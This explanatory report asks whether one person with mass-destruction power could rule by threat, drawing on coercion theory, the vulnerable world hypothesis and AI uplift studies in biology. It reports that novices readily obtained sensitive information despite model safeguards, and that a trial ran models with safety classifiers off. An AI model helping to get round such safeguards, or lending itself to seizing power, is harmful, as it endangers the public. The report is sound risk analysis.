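# Could a person with superhuman powers impose a dictatorship by threatening mass destruction?

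## The argument and the terms it uses

This report asks whether a person who could destroy a city, a country or all of humanity at will could rule by threat alone. In a simple case, someone can level any city on Earth and has proved it by levelling an uninhabited island at an hour announced in advance. The person tells a national government to hand over power within a week or lose its largest city. The person has no army or political party. The government can give in or refuse.

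Seizing power by threatening mass destruction is a form of coercion, which means getting others to do what one wants by threatening them with harm. The people threatened still choose whether to comply. Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory of coercion during the Cold War, with nuclear-armed states in mind, but most of it applies to anyone who makes a threat. The threatener is the person, group or state that makes a demand and threatens harm if it is refused. The target is the government or society being threatened. A capability is superhuman if it gives one person power to act or destroy far beyond what any unaided person has had. It may lie in the person's body or mind, or in a tool that the person controls.

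The argument that the person in the example would end up ruling rests on five premises:

1. One person can cause mass destruction at will.
2. Nobody can disarm, defend against or deter that person.
3. The target believes that the threatener will carry out the threat if it refuses.
4. The target believes that the threatener will spare it if it complies.
5. What the threatener extracts amounts to continuing rule.

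All five premises must hold at once. If soldiers can seize the person asleep, the government doesn't need to consider the threat. If ministers think the person is bluffing, they will refuse, and if they think the city will be destroyed whatever they do, they gain nothing by surrendering. Even if they believe the person would destroy the city if refused and spare it if obeyed, the person might get only a large ransom, not a dictatorship. Premises 3 and 4 are about what the government believes, so the threatener's sincerity doesn't settle whether either premise is true.

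### Coercion and brute force

Brute force is taking or doing what one wants directly, without needing anyone's compliance. The contrast with coercion comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who illustrates it in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) with the example of getting a man to jail. Blows can disable him, but then somebody has to carry him. A "come-along" hold hurts until he moves and eases when he does, so he walks there himself. Schelling concludes that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration."

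Governing requires many people to cooperate. Clerks have to process orders, police have to enforce them, and taxpayers have to pay. A person can destroy a city by brute force, but ruling the country around it requires officials and citizens to keep doing things they would rather not do. Destructive power alone does not secure that cooperation, so the argument also depends on threats and on what people believe about them.

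According to Schelling, coercion works only if the victim expects the harm, knows what the threatener wants, and can avoid the harm by complying. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because a bargain is possible only if both prefer compliance to the threatened harm. Someone known to want cities destroyed for its own sake could therefore kill millions of people without being able to coerce anyone.

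### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to stop the target from doing something, while compellence uses one to make the target do something or give something up. Schelling (1966) coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* and illustrated the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a lane deters others from driving through, because they would have to decide to crash. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves is trying to compel, and still has to decide whether to crash.

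Ohnishi (2023), in *Perspectives on Nuclear Threats*, explains that deterrence preserves the status quo at the moment of the threat, while compellence changes it. The same ambition can therefore change category. Demanding the presidency is compellence, but once the threatener holds the office, demanding to be left there is deterrence. Ohnishi allows for this case, in which a party first changes the facts and then threatens anyone who would change them back. Some demands fit either description. Russia's warnings to Western states to stop arming Ukraine count as deterrence if each delivery is a separate act, and as compellence if the deliveries form one continuing policy. A dictator who ruled by threat would need deterrence to keep the office and compellence whenever a decree required someone to act.

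Most writers think compellence is harder than deterrence, and the person in the example has to begin with it. It is harder partly because the threatener has to act, or commit itself to acting, and set a deadline, whereas a state that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait. Without a deadline, the target can stall. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who offered during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this bad strategy because the Soviet Union could have used the time to finish installing its missiles. Too short a deadline also fails, because the target cannot comply even if it wants to; no government could transfer its army, treasury and courts in an afternoon.

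When the deadline arrives, the threatener must either act or back down. Schelling thought that threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves was a poor way to compel, because people may not believe the threat until the bomb has gone off and the damage is done. In a film he cites, a pirate puts a knife to the throat of the only man who knows where the money is. The mate laughs, because everyone present knows that the man cannot tell them if his throat is cut. A person who can destroy any city is somewhat better placed than the pirate, because there are other cities left to threaten after the first, but each city destroyed also removes part of what the threatener hoped to rule.

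Compliance with a compellent threat is also hard to disguise. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, a small island off its coast held by its Nationalist rivals, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Schelling recalls that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, saw no vital interest in Quemoy and yet held that the United States must not leave it under duress. The humiliation of giving in can be worse than the loss of the thing demanded. In the example, those who gave in would suffer that humiliation in addition to losing control of the whole government.

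Demands also differ in how clearly they define how much the target must do. "Stop where you are" is clear, "go back" leaves the distance uncertain, and "cooperate" has no natural end. A demand for power is close to the open-ended extreme.

The record of threats between states partly fits this reasoning. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and that stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims in only 36 percent of attempts. These rates do not by themselves show that compellence is harder than deterrence, because successful deterrence is hard to count. Nobody can be sure that the Soviet Union would have invaded Western Europe without the threat of war. Schelling also did not want the distinction pressed too far. The naval blockade of Cuba was meant to compel, but once the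 American ships were in position they could wait, and Soviet captains approaching the line had to choose whether to risk a collision. A clever threatener may be able to gain some of the advantages of deterrence in the same way.

### Credibility and assurance

Credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Assurance is the promise, stated or implied, that the threatener will not do the harm if the target complies. A child who doubts that punishment will ever come keeps misbehaving, and so does a child who expects it regardless. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes how vague warnings of his anger made some impression on one of his children, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." By then the threat was entirely believable, but it no longer depended on what the children did.

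Deterrence and compellence both require a believable threat of punishment for defiance and a believable promise of restraint after compliance (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*). Under deterrence, the target sees the promise kept each day that it complies and goes unpunished, but under compellence it has to take the promise largely on trust. In Schelling's example, a soldier is ordered to move back a mile or be shot. If he obeys, he would like to know that he won't be ordered to move a second mile, but without a long record of kept promises, the other side can do little to assure him.

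Ellsberg (1968) models a threat as a small game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes the victim. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which gives the victim some reason to doubt most threats. But the victim does not have to be certain of punishment to give in. It only has to think the probability of punishment is at least the critical risk, which is the lowest probability at which complying is better for the victim than refusing.

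Let *c* be the harm to the target from giving in and *d* the harm from the threatened destruction. If compliance guarantees safety, the critical risk is *c*/*d*. A government that thinks surrendering power would be a tenth as bad as losing the city does better to surrender if it puts the chance of destruction after refusal above 10 percent. If it also sees a 30 percent chance of losing the city after it complies, the critical risk rises to 40 percent, because it would bear that remaining risk as well as the loss of power. If *p* is the chance of destruction after refusal and *q* the chance after compliance, giving in is better only when *p* − *q* is greater than *c*/*d*. The threatener therefore gains as much from lowering *q* as from raising *p* by the same amount, but looking ready to do anything may raise both.

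The calculation treats the target as a single rational decision-maker, a simplification Schelling warned against in the same chapter. Changing a person's mind may be enough to coerce that person, but coercing a government may require a change in who holds authority within it. He thought that Hitler could not be coerced but that some of his generals could, and those generals tried to remove Hitler and failed. In the example, a president who stands to lose everything might refuse terms that most citizens would accept, or might flee and leave nobody with the authority to surrender.

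### Immunity, concession and dictatorship

A person whom nobody could stop would not necessarily rule. At least three results are possible, and each requires something very different from the target.

*Immunity from interference* means only that the authorities leave the threatener alone. Schelling's example is a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies explosives to London anarchists. The police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries explosive in his jacket, keeps a hand on the trigger, and has persuaded them that he would set it off. "What is effective is the belief those people have in my will," he explains. His threat deters the police, but he doesn't govern anyone. Nuclear-armed states also use their weapons mainly to deter attacks.

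*A single concession* is something the target does once under threat, such as paying a ransom, releasing a prisoner or changing a policy. The target can work out what it would lose by complying, meet the demand and hope the matter is over. A kidnapper who returns the victim and disappears with the money has coerced the family successfully without acquiring any authority over them.

*Dictatorship* is continuing rule by one person whom no one can lawfully check or remove. A dictator's demands never end, and most concern small matters, such as a tax return, a court ruling or a local official's quiet refusal to pass on an order. Schelling observed that where compliance takes time, as with tribute or sustained good behaviour, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that can be repeated. When Julius Caesar governed Gaul, he kept several hundred hostages from the tribes he trusted least.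 He had selective force, the ability to punish particular people for particular acts, as police can. A city-destroying weapon does not provide this. Threatening a city might win a formal surrender, but premise 5 depends on whether the threat would also make a tax official obey.

### Where the power lies

The example left open how one person came to be able to destroy cities. The power might be part of the person's own body or mind, perhaps through biological enhancement. In that case, nobody could confiscate it or switch it off from outside, but its owner couldn't use it while asleep, and it would be lost when the owner died unless others had it too.

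The power might instead lie in a tool. Huemer (2020) imagines technology cheap enough to let any individual destroy the species, and expects that someone would promptly use it. Such a weapon would be a poor basis for one person's rule, since rivals could get it too. An advanced AI system could do much more than destroy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate dangers. He associates the first with people such as terrorists, who want to do damage, and the second with a dictator or rogue company that uses a system it controls to dominate everyone else. A system that could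 watch, administer and police a population might supply the selective force that a bomb lacks. The more of that work it did, the less its owner would need anyone's compliance, and the closer the case would come to brute force.

Finally, the power might belong to an office. The President of the United States has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Military advisers may give advice, but they have to pass on and carry out the President's order. One person therefore formally has the power to destroy any city, but the order travels through a command system that people have to run. That system consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by some estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). When a president leaves office, the authority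 passes to the next one.

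## Whether one person could gain the power to destroy a society

Premise 1 is that one person can cause mass destruction at will. Apart from rulers who commanded armies or arsenals, nobody has ever had such power, and much political philosophy assumes that nobody does. Thomas Hobbes argued in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal by nature. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Without a government, everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else. Hobbes thought the most reasonable defence was "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger, but nobody can achieve this alone when people can all kill each other.

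Hobbes also considered what would follow if someone could. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of the same book, he wrote that people set up a sovereign by consent because none of them could win dominion over the rest by force. Had there been a man "of power irresistible", there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, but he applied similar reasoning to human conquerors in chapter 20. There he described a form of government in which people, for fear of death, authorise the actions of whoever has their lives in his power. He wrote that it differs from government by agreement only in that people fear the ruler instead of each other.

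On this account, someone who threatened people with irresistible power could become their sovereign as soon as they submitted. But Hobbes distinguished having power from reigning. He wrote that God's power extends to animals and lifeless objects, but that God reigns only over those who understand his commands and hope for his rewards or fear his threats. Even a person with unlimited power to destroy would therefore not govern unless people responded to that power.

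In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains law partly by "approximate equality", his term for the fact that no individual is so much more powerful than others that he can dominate them without help for more than a short period. "Even the strongest must sleep at times," he adds. Because nobody can be safe through strength alone, people need a system of mutual restraint, despite its irritations. Such a system is possible because those willing to keep the rules are normally stronger together than any likely combination of offenders, and so can punish them effectively.

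Hart thought that if some people were vastly stronger than the rest, punishing them would fail and would be at least as dangerous as the wrongs it was supposed to stop. He thought the only workable arrangement would then be for weaker people to accept the rule of stronger ones on the best terms they could get. The argument for dictatorship by threat predicts something similar, but with a single ruler. Because resources are scarce, Hart expected several rival centres of power, each grouped around its own "strong man", with occasional wars and an uneasy peace between them. He pointed to relations between states as a real case of great inequality, and left open whether atomic weapons would even out the balance once everyone had them.

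Both writers think equality depends on how much harm people can do and on how vulnerable they are. Someone who could level a city but died as easily as anyone else would be unequal only in the capacity to do harm, which is what Premise 1 concerns.

### Huemer's extrapolation

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer argues that technology is on course to give individuals the power to destroy a society. He expects technologies to keep becoming more potent, so that their users can produce larger effects, and more efficient, so that the same effect takes less money, time, effort and expertise. He also expects them to remain pervertable, because a power to do good can usually also do harm. For example, the fuel that lets jet aircraft carry many people a long way quickly also made them weapons in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

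Huemer observes that individual criminals have so far been able to do only limited damage. Terrorists have killed hundreds of people and in one case thousands, but killing more than that has required a government. If the three trends continue for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, though Huemer doesn't claim to know how. He fears that the only remedy may be to monitor everyone closely, which is what the title refers to.

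Huemer's further claim that somebody would use such a power depends more on how many people have it than on a dark view of human nature. If each of 8 billion people had the means, and a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding to use them in a given year, eight people a year would decide to do so on average, and the chance of a year with none would be about 0.03 percent. A reader suggested changing people's genes or upbringing to make them less inclined to do harm. Huemer replied that evolution and culture already discourage suicide and murder, and have made both rare, but not rare enough for a world in which billions of people could each kill everyone.

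Another reader objected that the harm one person can do may not be growing relative to the size of civilisation. A prehistoric killer could murder a few members of a small tribe, while a modern terrorist can kill thousands out of billions. By the time anyone can destroy a planet, humanity may live on several. Huemer answered that people are much closer to building weapons that could kill everyone on Earth than to settling elsewhere. The objection matters less for coercion than for extinction, because a government would take the loss of its capital seriously however many people lived elsewhere.

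A bigger difficulty is that the trends don't show when one person could gain this power, and that "efficient" can refer to either the cost of each additional unit of destruction or the cost of being able to produce any at all. For nuclear weapons, these costs are very different. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. A later American hydrogen bomb, the B83, cost about $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including its development and testing. Its yield is up to 1.2 megatonnes, or about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. But only a state that has already paid for the reactors, factories and laboratories can build bombs at that price. As far as anyone knows, no private person has built a nuclear weapon in the more than eighty years since the first one.

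The hijackers of 2001 seized aeroplanes that a large industry had built, fuelled and maintained. A small group can sometimes do great damage this way without much expertise or money of its own. But the method depends on surprise, and airlines responded by strengthening cockpit doors. Someone who wanted to rule would need a power that still worked after everyone knew about it.

### Easy nukes

Huemer's argument would need less extrapolation if some very destructive weapon were already easy to make and nobody had noticed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper that Nielsen examines. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states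 cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining a world with "easy nukes", in which scientists in the 1930s found a simple process that let almost anyone make a nuclear weapon. Making one actually requires rare materials and a large industrial effort, but those scientists could not have known this in advance. Bostrom works through the likely consequences of easy nukes, which are horrendous, and concludes that humanity was lucky.

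Nielsen makes the example look less far-fetched by calculating how little energy a nuclear explosion requires. A kilotonne is a little over 4 trillion joules, or roughly $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity, so energy accounts for little of a weapon's cost. The main obstacle for a private person is getting the nuclear material, which is hard to produce and which governments control under treaty. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that someone who had the material would find it alarmingly simple to build a crude bomb.

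One objection is that an easy method of mass destruction would have turned up by now. Nielsen accepts that this has some force against methods that could arise by accident, such as a form of water that turned all other water solid. But even over billions of years, chance events produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and somebody who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. Expert confidence is also a poor guide to what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off.

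To show how such a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. The inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so a chemist who managed to start a fire could set the sands alight across the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then it would be easy to do.

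Nielsen calls simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods "recipes for ruin". He now thinks their existence depends partly on accidents of history, not only on the laws of physics and the level of technology, as he once thought. For example, a germ that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can fight it. The same knowledge might therefore give someone power over one society but not another.

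None of this shows that a recipe for ruin exists on Earth. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which it is extremely unlikely that capabilities will appear that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He also imagines a range of positions between the two.

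If a weapon were easy to make, rivals could make it too, so the threatener would need secrecy to keep a monopoly. Nielsen's examples suggest that this secrecy would be fragile. After reading McPhee's interview with Taylor, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman worked through the bomb design himself. Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which saying a demon's true name summons it. In the example that opened the discussion, the threatener levels an uninhabited island to prove that the power is real, which would also show every capable scientist that such a weapon is possible.

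### Biological enhancement

A person might instead have the power because of what they are, in which case rivals could not simply copy a design. But it is hard to see how an enhanced body could release enough energy to level a city by itself. A one-kilotonne explosion, which is small for a nuclear weapon, releases about 4 trillion joules. A person takes in roughly 10 million joules from food each day, so it would take more than a thousand years of meals to supply that much energy. Enhancement is more likely to matter by making someone clever enough to design a weapon, take over other people's weapons or persuade others to help.

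In a 2025 debate over "superbabies", children genetically engineered for very high intelligence, several critics feared that enhanced people would rule everyone else, and one described the likely result as a "god-emperor" world. Supporters replied that most people are kind or at least harmless and that greater intelligence would not change this. Critics answered that most people have never held much unaccountable power, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with it.

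Supporters also argued that enhanced humans could not improve themselves at a runaway pace, as an AI system might. Skulls have a fixed size, nobody can test changes to a brain in a computer simulation, and children need years of care and teaching. One critic replied that humans gained power over other apes without any such runaway ability.

The reply most relevant to premise 1 was that people acting alone could not feasibly cause large-scale disasters. On this view, raising someone's IQ from 160 to 195 does not produce a person who can sit in a room for ten years and then kill everyone, because great harm requires organisations, such as companies with thousands of employees. A critic asked what would happen if several superbabies befriended each other, and suggested that extra brainpower would make ordinary human conflicts more damaging.

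History largely supports the reply. The people responsible for the most deaths were rarely the cleverest of their time, and they killed through armies, police and officials. But the reply holds only if there is no easily executed method of mass destruction that a sufficiently clever person could find. Another participant worried that if there were an easy way to destroy the world that only people above a certain intelligence could discover, and a small fraction of them wanted to use it, the rest might not be able to stop them. This returns to the dispute between Bostrom's vulnerable world and Nielsen's friendly one, because a directed search for a recipe for ruin would require intelligence.

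Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a fuller account of how things might go wrong in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, and in its strong form it means a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen favours the technology and lists these arguments to test that view, without endorsing all of them. The essay is about whether cleverer people would hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. Three of its arguments nevertheless apply to a threatener:

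- Much research that depends on difficult ideas needs only consumer computers and conversation. Regulators would struggle to detect it, and amplification would speed it up more than it sped up regulation.
- Societies have learned to persuade, understand, detect and punish people of ordinary ability. They might do all of these less well with people far outside the usual range.
- Amplification could make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not an adult's self-control.

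Benson-Tilsen also worries that an early group of amplified people might become a close community, share the same mistakes and win more trust from society than they deserved. But this would concentrate power in a group rather than in one person, and each member would have equals who could recognise and oppose a plan to seize power. The essay assumes that the technology will be open to everyone, which would make a single unrivalled person even less likely.

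There would probably also be plenty of warning. In the discussion of the essay, one participant thought strong amplification through genetic selection might become technically possible within 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, while another guessed it was about 50 years away. On either estimate, it would take years more for the first children to grow up.

### How far AI helps non-experts

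An AI system could provide expertise to living adults. Most of the evidence concerns biology and chemistry, and it differs a good deal between computer tasks and laboratory work.

AI has improved novices' performance most on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions on written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds worked on longer programming and design problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets where the two groups could be compared. However,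 the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could. Of the participants, 89.6 percent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Lack of knowledge was no longer much of a barrier on these tasks.

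The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached similar conclusions. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report states that models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions, experimental plans and laboratory troubleshooting. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI assistance.

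A larger trial found much less benefit when novices had to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

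Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. Somewhat more AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every stage of the work, even where they did not finish it. In an analysis devised after the fact, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

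Participants' reports help explain the gap between on-screen and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. The models often gave wrong answers about which specific materials to use, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

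The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used mid-2025 models, and later models are more capable. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. The AI Security Institute's findings don't necessarily conflict with the trial's, because some novices in the trial succeeded, with and without AI, and a person can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out.

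AI companies reported more concern about their own models in 2026 than in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons of mass harm. It went further in 2026 with its strongest models. Its system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

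Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and limited direct access to vetted people and organisations. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic expected Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, to give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

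An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but criticised the evidence. Much of the judgment depended on a few human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the resources given to the model, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. They also worried that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

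These assessments concern what a model could do for someone. Safeguards reduce what most users can get from it, but a person who controlled the model could remove them. Even so, helping someone make a known weapon falls well short of giving them the power to destroy a society. The weapon may kill fewer people than intended, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas did. There is evidence of a growing risk that somebody will kill many people, but not yet that anyone could do so at will.

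### Killing many people and doing it on command

The difference matters because a weapon good enough for killing may not be reliable enough for making threats. Someone who only wants to kill can try at any time, against any victims, and needs to succeed only once. Huemer's argument is alarming because if enough people try, one of them may succeed even if each has a small chance. But for someone who wants to rule by threat, it isn't enough that one of many people might succeed, because that particular person's weapon has to work when they say it will.

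A threat is weaker if the weapon is unreliable. In the earlier example, the government would give in only if *p*, the chance of destruction after refusal, was above 10 percent. If the weapon works one time in twenty, *p* cannot exceed 5 percent, even if the government is certain that the threatener will try to use it, so the government should refuse. A weapon that works half the time could push *p* above 10 percent, which might be enough to win a single concession.

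Staying in power would require a more reliable weapon than a single threat would, because the ruler might have to carry out several threats. A weapon that works half the time has a 12.5 percent chance of working three times in a row. Even one that works 90 percent of the time has only about a 59 percent chance of working five times in a row. Each failure would give people a reason to refuse the next demand.

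The person would also need a weapon precise enough to spare those who obeyed. A contagious disease could kill more people than a bomb, but the person could not rely on it to strike a capital that refused and spare a province that agreed. It might also reach the person's own supporters. The person could hardly promise safety in return for obedience, so *q*, the chance of destruction after compliance, might be nearly as high as *p*. The weapon at the end of Huemer's extrapolation would have the same defect, since it would kill everyone, including those who obeyed.

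Nuclear explosives come closer to what a threatener needs, since they destroy a chosen place at a chosen time and a stockpile allows repeated attacks. The American president has authority over such a stockpile, but other people have to carry out the order. An AI system that could design, manufacture and deliver weapons might one day give one person the same power without those people. Existing trials measure something much narrower. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and about 6 percent completed the core tasks once. A threatener working alone would have to find the laboratory and materials in secret, and then succeed again whenever a target refused.

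## Whether others could disarm, defend against or deter that person

Premise 2 is that nobody can disarm, defend against or deter the threatener. The government in the original example has a week before it loses its largest city, and it would spend much of that week looking for alternatives to surrender. It could try to seize the person or destroy the weapon, limit the damage the weapon would do, or threaten something the person values. Any of these would be worth trying if it offered better odds than giving in, even if it might fail.

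### Capture and first strikes

Suppose a raid succeeds with probability *s*, and the threatener destroys the city if it fails. As before, *c* is the harm from giving in, *d* is the harm from the destruction, and *q* is the chance of destruction after compliance. The expected harm is (1 − *s*)*d* from a raid and *c* + *qd* from surrender, so the raid is the better choice when *s* is greater than 1 − *c*/*d* − *q*. The less the government trusts the threatener to spare the city after it complies, the lower the chance of success needed to justify a raid. If surrendering power would be a tenth as bad as losing the city, and the government fully trusts the threatener, the raid needs more than a 90 percent chance of success. If the government sees a 30 percent chance of losing the city even after it complies, the raid needs more than 60 percent.

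Nuclear-armed states face a similar calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares striking first with waiting, in a standoff where a state that waits survives. Striking first is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the loss from making the attempt. If *I* is negligible, winning must be worth more than a ninth of *D* to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of success, and more than nine times *D* to justify one with a 10 percent chance. Weapons that would survive almost any attack therefore protect their owner, even if the owner cannot stop any incoming missiles.

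Someone who can level a city but has an ordinary human body could be attacked while asleep or poisoned through food that other people have handled. To be safe, that person would need what nuclear strategists call a second-strike capability, a weapon that survives an attack and still works afterwards. Both superpowers had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s. Before then, according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, American war plans leaned much more towards attacking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Missile submarines did the most to make a second strike secure, because strategists thought it practically impossible to destroy them all at once. The United States also briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made accidents more likely.

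A person might imitate these methods by hiding, by being physically hard to kill, or by building a device that fires if its owner dies. Hiding can fail without the hider noticing. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the US could at one time identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. A person who was hard to kill would also have to withstand illness, poison and attacks during sleep, and soldiers might be able to confine someone they couldn't kill. A device that fires on its owner's death makes assassination useless, but a raiding party could still take the owner alive or disable the device first. If the owner died of a heart attack, the device could also destroy a city that had obeyed every order. That raises *q*, which gives the government more reason to risk a raid.

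The authorities must also be able to reach the person. In Nautilus, Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, describes a man in California who used malicious software to spy on women and girls and blackmail them. The FBI caught him, but he might have got away with it in a country that lacked the will or the means to investigate. A threat to destroy a capital would prompt a far larger search, and few governments would want to shelter the person responsible. Some might anyway, because the target was their enemy or because they feared being next.

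### Staying hidden while proving the power

A person who keeps the power secret is safe but gains nothing from it, and making a threat means giving up some of that secrecy. Bostrom describes a similar dilemma in an imagined world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work, but he can't persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the dangerous idea. Similarly, a sceptical government won't believe a vague boast, so the person would need to give a convincing demonstration, which would give the government's scientists evidence about how the weapon works and who might have built it.

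The weapon's maker should hide it until it works, because others could attack before then with little risk of retaliation. Once it works, the maker has to reveal it to make demands. States that compete over a new technology have similar reasons to hide their progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold suggests that a country close to a decisive breakthrough in AI might spread false information that it was behind. A rival that can't tell how advanced a project is may then miss a real danger or attack a harmless project. Governments could make the same two mistakes with individuals, since a hoaxer and someone able to carry out the threat might send much the same message.

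Coercion from hiding would still be possible. Someone could announce the time and place of an explosion in advance, which would prove a connection to it, and use a digital signature to show that later messages came from the same sender. That might be enough to extract a ransom. Governing from hiding would be much harder, because a ruler has to find out whether officials are carrying out orders. That takes informants, any of whom might lead the authorities to the ruler.

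### Whether defences could keep up

If the government can't find the person, it may still be able to defend against the weapon. Huemer doubts that this would work for long. In *The Case for Tyranny*, he argues that nobody can foresee every way someone might try to destroy humanity, and that destroying things is generally cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that when the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, said the United States would respond by building more missiles. A given number of missiles cost less than a system that could destroy them. Huemer says the Soviets then gave up the idea, although they kept a limited system around Moscow.

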